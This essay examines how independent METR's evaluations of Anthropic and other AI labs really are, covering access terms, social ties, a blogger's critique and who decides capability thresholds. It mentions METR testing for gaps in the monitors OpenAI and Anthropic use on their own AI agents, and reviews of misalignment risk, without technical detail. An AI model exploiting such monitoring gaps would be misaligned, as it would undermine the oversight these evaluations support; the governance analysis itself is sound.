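The terms of METR's work have varied a lot within a few months. In September METR (2026) did an unpaid assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. In the November investigation METR had control over its conclusions, but Anthropic decided which evidence the public saw.

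Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to get the kind of access employees have. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially.

The blogger SE Gyges doesn't think METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that an auditor with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't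 make its supervisors leave.

These are serious objections, and the research on roles and social influence supports the first. A reviewer with no financial stake in the company can still share its view of the world. METR's record is a partial answer. In May, METR told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate, and in November it published a finding less reassuring than Anthropic's own. But each time, it has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the current risk. It would have agreed if the risk really was low, and also if it shared Anthropic's blind spots. Reviewers from a different background who don't know anyone at the company would help show which explanation is right.

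Work at other companies is newer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had removed almost nothing from the report that was important to its conclusions. METR has since listed Amazon as a partner.

METR has also looked for weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. If a test like that finds a gap, the company can usually close it without stopping anything or admitting that its strategy was wrong.

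Anthropic has much more to lose by accepting a judgement that a threshold has been crossed, and METR has no power over that decision. METR's staff can write that Anthropic's models have probably doubled the speed of AI progress, but under Anthropic's policy a model becomes "highly capable" only when Anthropic concludes that it is.
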